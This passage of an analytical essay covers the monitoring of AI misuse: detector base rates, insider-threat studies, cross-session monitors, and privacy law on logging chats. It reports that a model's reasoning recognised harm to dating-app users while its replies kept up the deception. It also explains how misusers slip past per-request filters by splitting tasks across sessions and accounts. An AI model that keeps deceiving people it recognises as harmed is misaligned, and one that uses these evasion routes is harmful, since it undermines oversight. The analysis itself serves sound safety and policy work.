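The 46 percent figure depends on the two stages erring independently, so that the second review is no more likely to flag an innocent user the detector flagged than any other innocent user. Their errors will often be related, because the innocent people a detector flags are mostly those whose text looks like misuse, such as novelists and security testers, and a reviewer who reads the same text may make the same mistake. Suppose the provider measured the 1 percent on ordinary accounts, but the review keeps 20 percent of the detector's false flags. Then about 20,000 innocent users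 remain on the list, and only 4 percent of its flags are right. If the review kept every false flag and dropped a tenth of the correct ones, the list would be slightly worse than before. A second stage therefore helps most when it uses different information from the first, such as payment records or a call to the user's employer.

### The same detector at an employer

At an employer with 10,000 staff, ten of them misusers, the same detector would on average flag 9.5 misusers and about ten innocent people. Nearly half the flags would be correct before any second review, and about 99 percent after it. These shares are higher than in the provider's case only because the base rate is 100 times higher. With one misuser among the 10,000, about 9 percent of flags would be correct before the review and 90 percent after it.

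These figures are for a detector that checks each person once. If it runs every working day and flags 0.1 percent of innocent staff each time, it will produce about 2,500 false flags in a 250-day working year. Even if it eventually caught all ten misusers, less than half a percent of the flags would be correct.

A false positive rate means little without a unit, such as a request, a day or an account. If a classifier wrongly flags one innocent request in a thousand, and its errors are independent, someone who makes 1,000 innocent requests has a 63 percent chance of at least one false flag. A provider that opened a case after every flag would mostly investigate its heaviest users.

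### Four ways to spot a misuser

Some detectors look for known patterns. An employer might write a rule that flags anyone who has resigned and then copies many files to a removable drive. A specific rule produces few false alarms, but it catches only what somebody thought of in advance.

Other detectors compare people's behavior with their own past behavior. If an accountant normally opens 20 files a day and one day opens 2,000, that stands out even if nobody has written a rule about it. However, people also change their habits for innocent reasons, such as starting a new project. And someone who opens an AI account to commit fraud has no history of legitimate use to compare against.

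A detector can also compare people with others who do the same job, since accessing 2,000 files is normal for an archivist but strange for a receptionist. Employers can identify these peers from organization charts, but an AI provider often doesn't know a consumer's job. Unusual behavior may also be a poor guide to misuse, since the riskiest of the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied often looked ordinary.

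Content classifiers analyze the text itself. They are the natural choice for an AI provider because they need no user history and can act on a user's first message. But a misuser and an innocent user can write the same thing, and the text alone can't distinguish them.

### How the saboteurs came to light

In the 49 acts of sabotage covered by Keeney and colleagues' 2005 study, organizations mostly learned of the attack from the damage. Someone noticed an irregularity in the data or the system in 63 percent of the cases, and the system failed in 42 percent (some cases involved both). People outside the security staff, including customers and supervisors, detected 71 percent of the incidents.

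Investigators identified 75 percent of the insiders through manual procedures alone, and another 19 percent through a mix of manual and automated ones. System logs, most often remote access records, helped in 70 percent of the cases. Identifying an insider could take a long time. One developer altered his former employer's web pages three weeks after losing his job, and the first investigation failed to identify him. A month and a half later he returned, reset the network's passwords and changed 4,000 pricing records.

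About three quarters of the insiders tried to hide their identity or their actions. In 60 percent of cases, the insider used a compromised account, such as a colleague's, and 92 percent of those accounts had shown no suspicious activity before the first incident. A detector monitoring such an account would have had nothing to flag until the attack began.

Monitoring tools have improved since 2002, but these attacks came to light mainly through the damage they caused, which an AI provider seldom sees. A provider can invite outside reports, as Anthropic does for the services covered by its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), but victims often don't know whose model was involved.

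### A test on 5,500 real employees

The US government's ADAMS program (Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales) tested whether software could do better. In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (2013), Senator, Goldberg and colleagues used records from about 5,500 people at a company they were not allowed to name. Software on each workstation recorded logins, files, emails, printing and browsing, about 1,000 actions per person per day.

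A separate team led by CERT wrote scenarios based on real insider cases and added fake malicious activity to the records of suitable employees. The researchers building the detectors learned which activity was fake only after producing their results. The simulated insiders made up about 0.2 percent of users, and their fake activity fell on 0.08 percent of user-days (one person's activity on one day).

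In the data for September 2012, 13 invented insiders were active on 98 user-days. The table compares two of the detectors. The first looked for days that were unusual for a given user, and the second looked for a specific scenario in which an ambitious employee enlists colleagues to steal material for a rival company.

| Detector | AUC | Malicious days in its top 50 | In its top 500 | In its top 5,000 |
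|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual for this person | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Ambitious leader scenario | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen malicious day above a randomly chosen innocent one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The first detector had an excellent AUC, but fewer than 1.5 percent of its 5,000 top-ranked days were malicious, and an analyst who had time to check only the top 500 would have found three malicious days. The scenario detector had a much lower AUC, partly because it ignored 33 malicious days that didn't fit its assumptions, but an analyst checking its top 500 days would have found 43.

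Luck also helped the scenario detector. In the red team's main scenario that autumn, three colleagues stole intellectual property to start a company, and this closely resembled the scenario the detector was designed to find. A detector based on web browsing did badly because the invented insiders hardly used the web. Senator and colleagues warn that such results are only as good as the cases somebody chose to insert.

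The results look better when counted by person than by day, since an investigator needs to catch an insider only once. One method ranked all six of the insiders invented for October in the top 5 percent of users, or about 275 people. For each group of insiders, at least one of four methods also ranked a member in its top 31, and an investigator could probably have traced the others from there. These rankings are good enough to tell an analyst where to look first, but far too weak to justify accusing anyone. The researchers did not consider the system ready for deployment yet.

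Their prototype, PRODIGAL, later went through longer tests. Young, Memory and colleagues report in *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* that, in eight months of data, it detected many kinds of scenario its developers had not foreseen. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* reports that, over 16 months, a combination of detectors came within five percent of the best individual ones. Such a combination is useful because an employer can't know in advance which detector will be best.

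Few researchers can get real records like these, so many test their methods on synthetic datasets from CERT, in which software generates the logins, emails and files of an imaginary company. In one popular release, 70 of the 1,000 employees are malicious. That 7 percent is 35 times the share in ADAMS, so a detector's flags will be right far more often than they would be at a real company. Simulated employees probably also behave more regularly than real ones, who cover for sick colleagues and forget their passwords. And a detector may learn the quirks of the software that generated the attacks instead of how insiders behave. A high score on this data shows that a method can find planted patterns, which is much easier than finding a real malicious employee.

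### From single requests to whole accounts

An AI provider can check each request as it arrives, which gives the provider a chance to prevent harm. Guru and colleagues describe real-time safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models that block requests for things like ransomware.

How much a classifier catches depends heavily on its training data. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tested monitors on two collections of harmful conversations, and false alarms stayed within the chosen limit on both. The monitors caught nearly everything in the first collection, where they used a classifier trained for that task, but always less than 80 percent in the second, where they used a general safety classifier. A provider that reports a sensitivity of 95 percent should therefore also say which conversations it tested on.

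Checking requests one at a time also misses harm that a user spreads over many innocuous ones. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator, but the safeguards were less consistent when the operator divided the work among smaller sessions. In another, a buyer in Moscow asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Each request looked mundane, but the buyer explained in briefings to a director how the purchases would evade European trade controls.

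A provider can instead summarize an account's activity over weeks, as Anthropic did for the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues analyzed. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested a more mechanical version. Experts list the components that a particular kind of harm requires. After each session, a language model checks which of these the AI's answers have supplied, and the system adds them to a permanent inventory for that user. It flags the user once the inventory covers enough of a list. Harmless sessions add nothing to the inventory, so a misuser can't hide the evidence by also doing a lot of ordinary work.

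In a test with 336 cases, a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6 percent of the attacks, while Magnet caught 75 percent, which strongly supports looking across sessions. The session detector's precision (positive predictive value) was 96.2 percent, but half of the test cases were attacks. At the same detection and false alarm rates, both detectors' precision would be lower where attacks are rarer. The published percentages are consistent with three false alarms among 168 harmless cases for the session detector and six for Magnet.

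Six out of 168 is a false positive rate of 3.6 percent. Among the 100 million accounts in the earlier example, Magnet would flag 750 misusers and about 3.6 million innocent people, so roughly one flag in 4,800 would be correct. The false positive rate might be lower in practice, because some of the harmless test cases were failed attacks rather than ordinary conversations. Magnet also recognizes only the kinds of harm that experts have listed, and Isak and Dressman assumed that each attacker used a single account.

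A flag can also come too late. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. For each harmful transcript, they marked the stretch between the agent's first harmful step and the point where it carried out the harmful goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls within this stretch, since an earlier flag interrupts harmless work and a later one can't prevent the harm. When the harm was spread over many requests, the better monitors reached an AUC of 0.95, but all of them were poor at locating it. The benchmark allows a monitor to flag up to 10 percent of harmless transcripts. That limit is reasonable for comparing monitors in a laboratory, but a monitor that flagged harmless accounts at the same rate could flag about ten million people on a service with 100 million accounts.

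Employers that deploy an AI system can log things that the provider may never see, such as which internal files an agent opened. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for logs at every stage from the prompt to the final answer, and list misuse as one of 14 threats the logs should cover. They don't measure how much misuse this would catch. But without such logs, an employer couldn't compare an employee's use of the system in one month with that employee's normal use or with a colleague's.

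### What the dating apps looked like at each level

The unit of analysis matters. For example, the studio behind the fake dating apps that Anthropic uncovered used AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

| What a reviewer examines | What it contains | What the reviewer might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| One message | Small talk or flirting | Nothing |
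| One conversation | A character who stays in role and avoids video calls | A companion app |
| One account | Many characters working from similar instructions | A busy companion app |
| All the studio's accounts | Throwaway organizations serving more than 20 apps | Someone is hiding the size of the business |
| The apps themselves | Advertising that promises real people, and charges for messages | Fraud |

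The instructions barred the personas from admitting that they were automated, but an honest role-playing app might also instruct a model to stay in character. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, the model's written reasoning identified the harm, but its replies stayed in character. In some of these, the person had disclosed a serious illness. Even a classifier that interpreted the chats perfectly would have struggled to detect the deception, because it was in the advertising, which the classifier didn't read.

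Grouping conversations also lets weak evidence add up. Suppose a classifier flags 1 percent of conversations on honest companion apps and 2 percent on deceptive ones (again, invented numbers). This difference is useless for judging a single conversation. But over 25,000 conversations, an honest app would produce about 250 flags and a deceptive one about 500. If the flags are independent, the honest app's total has a standard deviation of only about 16, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Someone would still have to investigate, because an honest app for bereaved people might reach 500 flags for innocent reasons.

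A provider has to know which accounts belong together before it can add up the evidence, and the studio rotated its traffic among many accounts. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment method, device fingerprint and internet address, since these are harder to change than a username. Such links can mislead, however. In one surveillance case, Anthropic found that two of the operations had used the same commercial VPN exit point, which any number of strangers may also use. It also connected nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were building an armed drone swarm, but eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance work. A link to a misuser is a good reason to examine an account, but it is weak evidence of what the account's owner has done.

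Human reviewers can do things the automated stages can't, such as download the app and read its promises to users. But they are slow, and if 99 flags in 100 are false, they may get into the habit of dismissing flags. A reviewer who first reads a model's summary and risk score will probably tend to agree with both, so the stages would again share errors. Hiding the score until the reviewer has made a judgment would take very little effort.

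### What ban counts can tell us

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals succeed. The figures in the table come from three Anthropic publications: *Platform Security* (2025), a later report, and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
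| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. The published totals don't show whether the company became less accurate as it banned more people or more willing to reverse a decision.

The 11.4 million bans aren't a count of misusers either. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says the company also bans people for signing up from an unsupported location or breaking its terms of service, and many of the bans may have been for those reasons alone.

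Only about 3.5 percent of banned users appealed in that period, so the 11 percent is not a reliable estimate of the share of bans that are mistaken. Someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal, and an innocent person may switch to another chatbot instead. Successful appeals amount to 0.4 percent of all bans, but the true share of mistakes could be much higher. Ban counts also exclude misusers whom the company never noticed.

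### Measuring a detector properly

A provider could estimate what share of its bans are correct by re-examining a random sample. If reviewers judged 400 cases without knowing the original reasons for the bans, the estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points. Publishing the results separately for each kind of violation would help, because detectors for fake sign-ups and for weapons work have little in common.

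To be 95 percent confident that the false positive rate is below 0.1 percent, a tester needs about 3,000 innocent accounts without a single false flag. Magnet's test had 168 harmless cases, too few to establish a rate that low.

Sensitivity is the hardest to measure, because nobody has a list of the misusers the detector missed. In the example with 100 million accounts, it misses 50, or about one in every two million unflagged accounts, so a random sample of those accounts would almost certainly contain none. A provider can instead plant realistic test cases among the real ones, as ADAMS did, but this only measures how well it catches the misuse that its testers can imagine.

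The provider could also estimate the number of misusers by comparing two separate sources of cases, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose its detectors find 300 misusers, reports from victims and the police lead to 200, and 60 people are on both lists. The detectors caught 60 of the 200 people in the reports, or 30 percent. If they catch the same share of all misusers, there are about 1,000. This again assumes that the two sources are independent. If careless misusers are more likely to end up on both lists, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. With 150 people on both lists, for example, the estimate falls to 400.

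Even a provider that knew all these rates would have to work out how much harm its safeguards prevent. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is acceptably low. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds for misuse. A developer can argue that its model isn't capable of enabling the harm, or that its safeguards keep the risk low despite the model's abilities. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the second kind for a hypothetical developer.

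The developer pays a red team to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards, and records how many requests each member gets answered in a given time. Constant bans would disrupt this test, so instead of banning members, the developer tells them when it would have done so and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes a banned person to get a new account past the identity checks. The developer therefore measures the effect of detection as time that a misuser loses.

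The developer then converts time into risk. Suppose a misuser needs answers to 300 requests and could make ten a day without safeguards, finishing in 30 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, reaching the same chance of success takes 90 days, and many people would give up first. The yearly risk is the number of attempts times the damage from a success times the average chance of success, given how long people are willing to keep trying. To find how much risk the AI system adds, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist without it.

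The developer keeps testing after release and promises to fix any serious weakness within a month. In an example simulation, a new technique defeats all the safeguards at once, and the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit, so a fix within a month is fast enough. Clymer and colleagues call the simulation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They add that the argument is hard to make where a few requests could do great harm.

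The method seems a good way to turn scattered test results into a decision, but it fits some authorized users better than others. The misusers in the model are novices with less than $30,000, and each spends more than two weeks on an attempt. A vetted biologist or a dishonest security tester needs less help and already has an account with fewer restrictions. The calculation also leaves out the burden on innocent users. A provider could make the risk look very low by banning everyone who mentions a virus, so it should publish its false positive rate next to its risk estimate.

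## How much monitoring is proportionate

A detector has to process everyone's messages to find a few misusers. In the earlier example of 1,000 misusers among 100 million accounts, it would process the messages of about 100,000 innocent people for every misuser. Some of them will be asking about a lump they have found, or planning a divorce their spouse doesn't know about.

European courts use a proportionality test to decide whether an intrusion on privacy is acceptable. Lawyers often divide it into four parts. The monitoring must have a legitimate aim. It must be suitable, meaning that it helps achieve the aim. It must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would work about as well. And it must strike a fair balance between its benefits and the burden on the people monitored. The test is useful for thinking about monitoring users of AI systems, even in countries where no court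 would apply it.

### The four parts applied to AI users

Any provider or employer can name a legitimate aim, such as preventing fraud, but records made for one purpose can serve another. *Surveillance at workplace* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights' summary of its cases, describes the case of Halford, a senior British police officer who sued for sex discrimination. The police had probably intercepted her office calls mainly to gather material for their defense. AI logs would be at least as tempting to an employer, since they may show who has asked for help with a job application or a complaint about a manager. An employer should therefore set the purpose of monitoring before it collects any records.

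Whether monitoring is suitable depends on evidence that it works. Personality scores for the whole workforce would probably fail this test, because nobody has shown that such scores predict insider acts. A filter that checks single requests is suitable for blocking requests for ransomware, but not for finding a user who splits a harmful task into many innocuous requests.

Necessity often rules out useful monitoring. If an accountant doesn't need the salary records, the employer can remove the access instead of reading the accountant's chats. When monitoring is necessary, it can still be narrow. The same summary describes a German supermarket that secretly filmed a cashier suspected of theft. The court accepted this partly because the filming lasted two weeks and covered only the area around the cash desk, and because few people saw the footage.

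Fair balance is the hardest part, and a rough calculation helps. Let b be the base rate of misuse, s the detector's sensitivity, p the chance that a flag comes early enough to prevent the harm, and H the harm one misuser would do. The harm prevented per user is then b × s × p × H. Against this stand c, the burden of being monitored at all, and f × r, the false positive rate times the extra burden of a mistaken investigation. Since nearly all users are innocent, monitoring does more good than harm only if:

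b × s × p × H > c + f × r

With one misuser in 100,000, a sensitivity of 95 percent and a 50 percent chance of acting in time, the harm H has to be at least about 210,000 times the burden c of monitoring one user, before counting false flags. That seems easy to satisfy if H is a stabbing and c is an automated check with no human reader, but much harder if c is a stranger reading your medical questions.

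Nobody can measure these quantities on one scale, and courts don't decide cases by adding up totals. The legal scholars Barański and Mirosławski contrast "interest balancing" with "balancing as reasoning", and find that the European Court of Human Rights has increasingly adopted the second approach in workplace cases. The court's best-known decision on monitoring messages depended on questions the national courts had failed to ask.

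### European rules for employers and providers

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an employee whose company had asked him to set up a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. The company recorded his messages in real time, printed them, and dismissed him after finding private ones. He knew that the company banned personal use, but apparently not that it might read his messages. A smaller panel of judges ruled against him in January 2016 by six votes to one. The Grand Chamber reversed this by eleven votes to six, holding that an employer's instructions "could not reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". It listed six factors for national courts to consider, which also apply easily to monitoring employees' use of a company's AI assistant.

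| Factor | What it could mean for an AI assistant at work |
|---|---|
| Advance notice | Staff know before they type that the employer may read their prompts |
| Extent and intrusiveness | The employer logs the files opened, or everything said |
| Reasons for monitoring | A specific risk, with stronger reasons for reading content |
| Less intrusive alternatives | Narrower access, or automated checks |
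| Consequences for the employee | A warning, or dismissal |
| Safeguards | Limits on who can open a log, and a record of each time they do |

An employee must also be able to ask a court whether the monitoring was lawful. Employers don't always have to give notice, though. The court later accepted secret filming of Spanish supermarket workers because their employer reasonably suspected serious misconduct and was losing a lot of stock.

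In *Guyvan v. Ukraine* (November 2025, final February 2026), the European Court of Human Rights applied the factors to phone records that contained no messages. A company could obtain an employee's records to work out who should pay for which calls, but it used them to check whether he had been abroad when the attendance register put him at work. It also collected the numbers he had been in contact with, which it didn't need. The Ukrainian courts had decided that none of this was personal data, so they never assessed whether the monitoring was justified. By the European Court's reasoning, an employer that logs only the times and topics of AI use still has to justify the logging.

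The European Convention on Human Rights binds states rather than companies. It affects employers indirectly, because national courts have to protect employees. The Bărbulescu factors don't directly govern a provider's relationship with its subscribers.

Data protection law binds both employers and AI providers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organization to collect no more personal data than its purpose needs and to delete the data when that purpose ends. It gives extra protection to information about health, religion and political opinions, which is common in chat logs, and restricts important decisions made by software alone. For a workplace assistant, the employer is usually responsible for these duties and the provider acts on its instructions. For a consumer chatbot, the provider is responsible. A provider that keeps a business customer's chats for its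 own safety work probably takes on some of the responsibility for them.

Providers often justify safety monitoring by their legitimate interests, a legal ground that requires them to weigh those interests against users' rights. Keeping their own service secure is a safer interest to cite than fighting crime in general. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes a 2024 case in which the Dutch regulator fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI more than €30 million and refused to accept other parties' interest in combating crime as a legitimate interest.

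The AI Act also bans using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. Its examples of such traits include nationality, number of children and level of debt, and debt is also a warning sign in insider research. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The penalties took effect that August, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

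The ban mainly concerns the police and companies working for them. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, exclude from it a private company that profiles customers to keep its service safe or protect its finances, as long as its purpose isn't to predict a specific crime. A provider that flags accounts for what their users have typed is therefore probably outside the ban, but one that scored its users for terrorism risk at the request of the police might not be. An employer's score for "likelihood of theft" also looks riskier than an alert about unusual payments. A separate ban on social scoring lets online platforms profile users for safety if the data is relevant and the consequences fit the seriousness of what the user did. That wouldn't cover a provider that bought data about its users' family lives to decide whose accounts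 to ban.

The rules that matter most for AI used to monitor staff have not taken effect yet. The EU's AI Act treats many such systems as high-risk, and employers will have to tell workers about them and put trained people in charge. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's regulator, AKOS. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until December 2027, the GDPR and national employment law mainly govern this monitoring.

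### What monitoring does to the people monitored

The law treats the burden of monitoring mainly as a loss of privacy, but monitoring may also affect how people behave. *Stripped of Agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2023) surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that those under monitoring more often broke workplace rules, for example by stealing equipment or deliberately working slowly. Since the reason could have been that employers monitor troublesome staff, the researchers also ran an experiment with about 200 employees. They told half of them that they were under surveillance and gave everyone a chance to cheat, and the monitored half cheated more. The researchers attribute this to people feeling less responsible for their own conduct when they are under surveillance. The effect was weaker among those who felt fairly treated.

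Cheating on a task in a study is very different from sabotage, but the result fits the Critical Pathway model, in which an employer's clumsy response can push a disgruntled employee closer to causing harm.

Ravid, White and colleagues (2023) found no evidence that electronic performance monitoring improved performance in a meta-analysis of 94 samples and more than 23,000 people. Monitoring slightly increased stress whatever form it took, though workers had better attitudes when it was open and less invasive. The systems studied mostly measured output rather than looking for misuse, so the findings don't establish whether security monitoring prevents harm, but they do show that good notice and narrow data collection won't entirely remove the stress. The Council of Europe's *Right to Privacy and Data Protection* treats stress from new workplace technology as a health and safety issue, which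 gives employers a reason to count it even when no private information is exposed.

Monitoring can also stop people from asking innocent questions, which researchers call a chilling effect. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell sharply after June 2013, when news broke of the US government's online surveillance. Most readers of these articles were presumably students or people following the news.

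Chatbot users could react more strongly to monitoring than people reading web pages, because a question about an abortion, an arrest or a banned party reveals more than a page view. They could also react less, since someone with a frightening symptom may ask regardless. A reasonable test would compare how often people ask sensitive questions before and after a provider announces a change in monitoring, using a similar service as a control. Users' beliefs matter here as much as the provider's actions, because a promise to delete everything can reassure only the users who know about it.

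### Designs from least to most intrusive

Providers don't have to choose between reading everything and knowing nothing.

| Design | What remains afterward | Who can read a chat | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated filter on each request | Nothing, or a bare alert | Nobody | Harm spread over many requests |
| Aggregate analysis | Descriptions of large groups of chats | Nobody, in its strictest form | A lone misuser |
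| Automated analysis of stored chats under the customer's keys | Chats, for a limited time | The customer | Misuse by the customer itself |
| Short retention that a flag can open | Chats, for a limited time | A few approved reviewers | Slow plans, and anything the detector doesn't flag |
| Full logging with routine human reading | Everything | Many reviewers | Whatever tired reviewers overlook |

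Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, is an example of aggregate analysis. A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. The system drops groups that are too small and checks the descriptions for private information. An analyst might learn that many people are asking for help with tax forms without seeing any of their chats.

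Aggregate monitoring, which reports only on groups above a minimum size, is a good way to discover kinds of misuse that nobody has written a rule for, such as a network of accounts producing spam. It doesn't identify which account to stop, and it would normally leave out one person planning an attack because a group of one is too small. For some safety investigations, Anthropic has kept the results linked to accounts and restricted who could see them. This makes the method more useful against individual misusers but removes much of its privacy protection.

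A provider can keep text for a short time and restrict who can read it. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which took effect on June 9, 2026, the company keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days. By default, none of its staff can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. After the 30 days, the company deletes the data unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

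How intrusive this design is depends heavily on the detector. If the detector in the earlier example wrongly flagged 5 percent of innocent users instead of 0.1 percent, reviewers could open the chats of five million innocent people, and the promise that nobody reads chats by default would mean much less.

How long logs are kept also matters. The schoolboy in Finland made his queries over nearly four months, so a 30-day log would have covered only about a quarter of that period at any one time. Isak and Dressman's system, Magnet, avoids this problem by keeping a permanent inventory of what each user has obtained. Magnet stores much less text, but users may mind a permanent record just as much.

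### The dispute over zero data retention

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule changed little for consumers, whose chats the company already kept. It mainly affected organizations with zero data retention, which had to give up that arrangement when using the new models. Anthropic predicted that the rule "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

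The customers had good reasons to object. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that they generally understood the safety argument, but many in regulated industries found the rule difficult to work with. Strict rules limit who may see privileged legal documents, unpublished financial information or reports on the safety of drugs. A company that lets another firm store its data may also have to notify all its own customers and change their contracts. A provider that keeps chats could also leak them or have to hand them over to a court.

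Providers argue that they cannot detect some misuse without stored data. An attacker can send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. At a press briefing, OpenAI's Aleah Houze described a user who asks about a flaw in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access and the security tools that can detect it in another. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they suggest an attack. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own assessment, adds that attackers have used stolen accounts and keys against the customers who owned them, and that Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by examining multiple requests together.

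Isak and Dressman's test, in which looking across sessions caught many more attacks, supports the providers on this point. But it doesn't follow that the provider has to hold the data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing in August. Customers keep their chats on infrastructure they control, or on OpenAI's under their own encryption keys. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a problem. Its staff can't open the chats even after a flag. (Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse are an exception, because the law requires reports of apparent abuse material.)

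In September, Anthropic announced a similar compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, after working with more than 100 customers. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts, and automated systems search a rolling window of it. Flags go directly to the customer's staff for review, so Anthropic's staff don't have to review them.

This suits a bank when an employee misuses the assistant or someone steals the bank's key. The bank is the likely victim, and it can compare the flag with personnel records that the provider never sees. It would be useless against the studio behind the fake dating apps, because the warning would go to the people running the fraud. OpenAI's design handles that case better because OpenAI also receives a signal and can act on it.

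However, a provider that can't read the chats also can't check whether a flag is wrong. OpenAI lets customers share chats to support an appeal, but the confidentiality rules that led an innocent customer to choose zero retention may also prevent it from sharing them. A guilty customer can choose what to share. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work in this area, lists appeals among the challenges for such systems. A provider that reads less may have to accept either more wrongful bans or more misusers who keep their accounts.

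The compromise is still incomplete. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* let eligible customers temporarily use its Fable models with zero retention for their own internal work, while automatic filters continued to check each request. This weakens the claim that retention is always necessary. The exemption is defensible because a known company's internal use probably has a lower rate of misuse than a service open to anyone, and Anthropic can withdraw it. But the exemption gives up the method that caught the stolen keys, so it should end when the replacement works.

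Consumers have gained nothing from this, because Private Safety Processing doesn't cover ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go or Pro plans, where people are most likely to discuss their health and marriages. Banks got better privacy because they could threaten to take their business elsewhere.

### The case for more monitoring, and for less

One argument for more monitoring is that the victims of misuse never agreed to bear the risk. Misuse can also happen too fast for periodic audits to catch it in time. Anthropic describes suspected ShinyHunters criminals who took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Sometimes only the provider has evidence that could have warned anyone. Stored chats can also clear innocent people, such as a novelist whose earlier chapters explain an alarming question.

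The case for less monitoring is that its burden falls almost entirely on innocent people, while a determined misuser can evade it by splitting the work between accounts or moving to a model on their own computer. Stored chats can leak, reviewers can abuse them, and governments can demand them for purposes the provider never intended. The benefits are also poorly measured. Catching "several" attacks is a reason to take retention seriously, but that count doesn't show how many innocent people's chats a provider had to keep to catch each one.

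The argument for more monitoring mostly supports automated analysis and short-term storage, while the argument for less is strongest against people reading chats, so a provider can accept much of both arguments. The right mix depends on the deployment.

### Choosing a level for three deployments

The figures below are invented, as before, but the reasoning doesn't depend on their exact values.

| | General chatbot | Company assistant with payroll access | Vetted biology service |
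|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 40 payroll staff | 5,000 scientists |
| Base rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Worst likely harm | Usually fraud; rarely, deaths | Theft and exposed salaries | Many deaths |
| Alternatives to monitoring | Filters and rate limits, which stop much of it | Narrow access, which stops most of it | Filters, which can't judge expert work |
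| Level chosen | 30 days' storage; people read only after two automated stages | Records of files opened; prompts read only for a stated reason | Full logging with scheduled expert review |

For the general chatbot, filters should check every request, and automated systems should look for patterns across each account's last 30 days. A second automated stage should check each flag before anyone reads a chat, since nearly all the first stage's flags would be wrong. If a chat names a victim and a date, the provider should skip the second stage and send it straight to a human reader, because someone could die during the delay. The provider shouldn't use human readers for spam, which it can limit automatically. It should store chats longer only for accounts that a system has already flagged, although longer storage for everyone would catch a few more people who plan slowly.

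The company with the payroll assistant should first remove access to salary records for the thousands of employees who don't need it. If 40 people keep access and one employee in 1,000 is a misuser, the chance that any of the 40 is a misuser is about 4 percent. Reading all their prompts would usually uncover no misuse, but it would expose private remarks, such as what they say about their boss. The assistant can instead record which salary files it opened, when and for whom, and alert the company when someone has it open an unusual number. Someone other than the employee's manager should approve any request to read the prompts themselves. Because payroll fraud may come to light only in an annual audit, the company could keep the access records for a year or two but delete the prompts after a month. Under the Bărbulescu factors, it should explain all of this to the staff beforehand.

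The biology service justifies much more monitoring. By the calculation above, with the same sensitivity and chance of acting in time, monitoring is worthwhile if the harm is more than about 21,000 times the burden on one user, and an engineered epidemic would be far worse than that. Filters aren't enough, since they can't detect an expert's intent and may not be running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a case in which they weren't.

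Waiting for a flag wouldn't work well here either, because legitimate work with dangerous pathogens looks dangerous. A detector that flagged 20 percent of the scientists would flag 1,000 people, nearly all of them innocent. It would be fairer for qualified biologists to regularly review a sample of everyone's work and compare it with the project each scientist described when applying. The provider should keep the logs for at least the length of the project and make sure that someone outside a laboratory receives any warnings about it.

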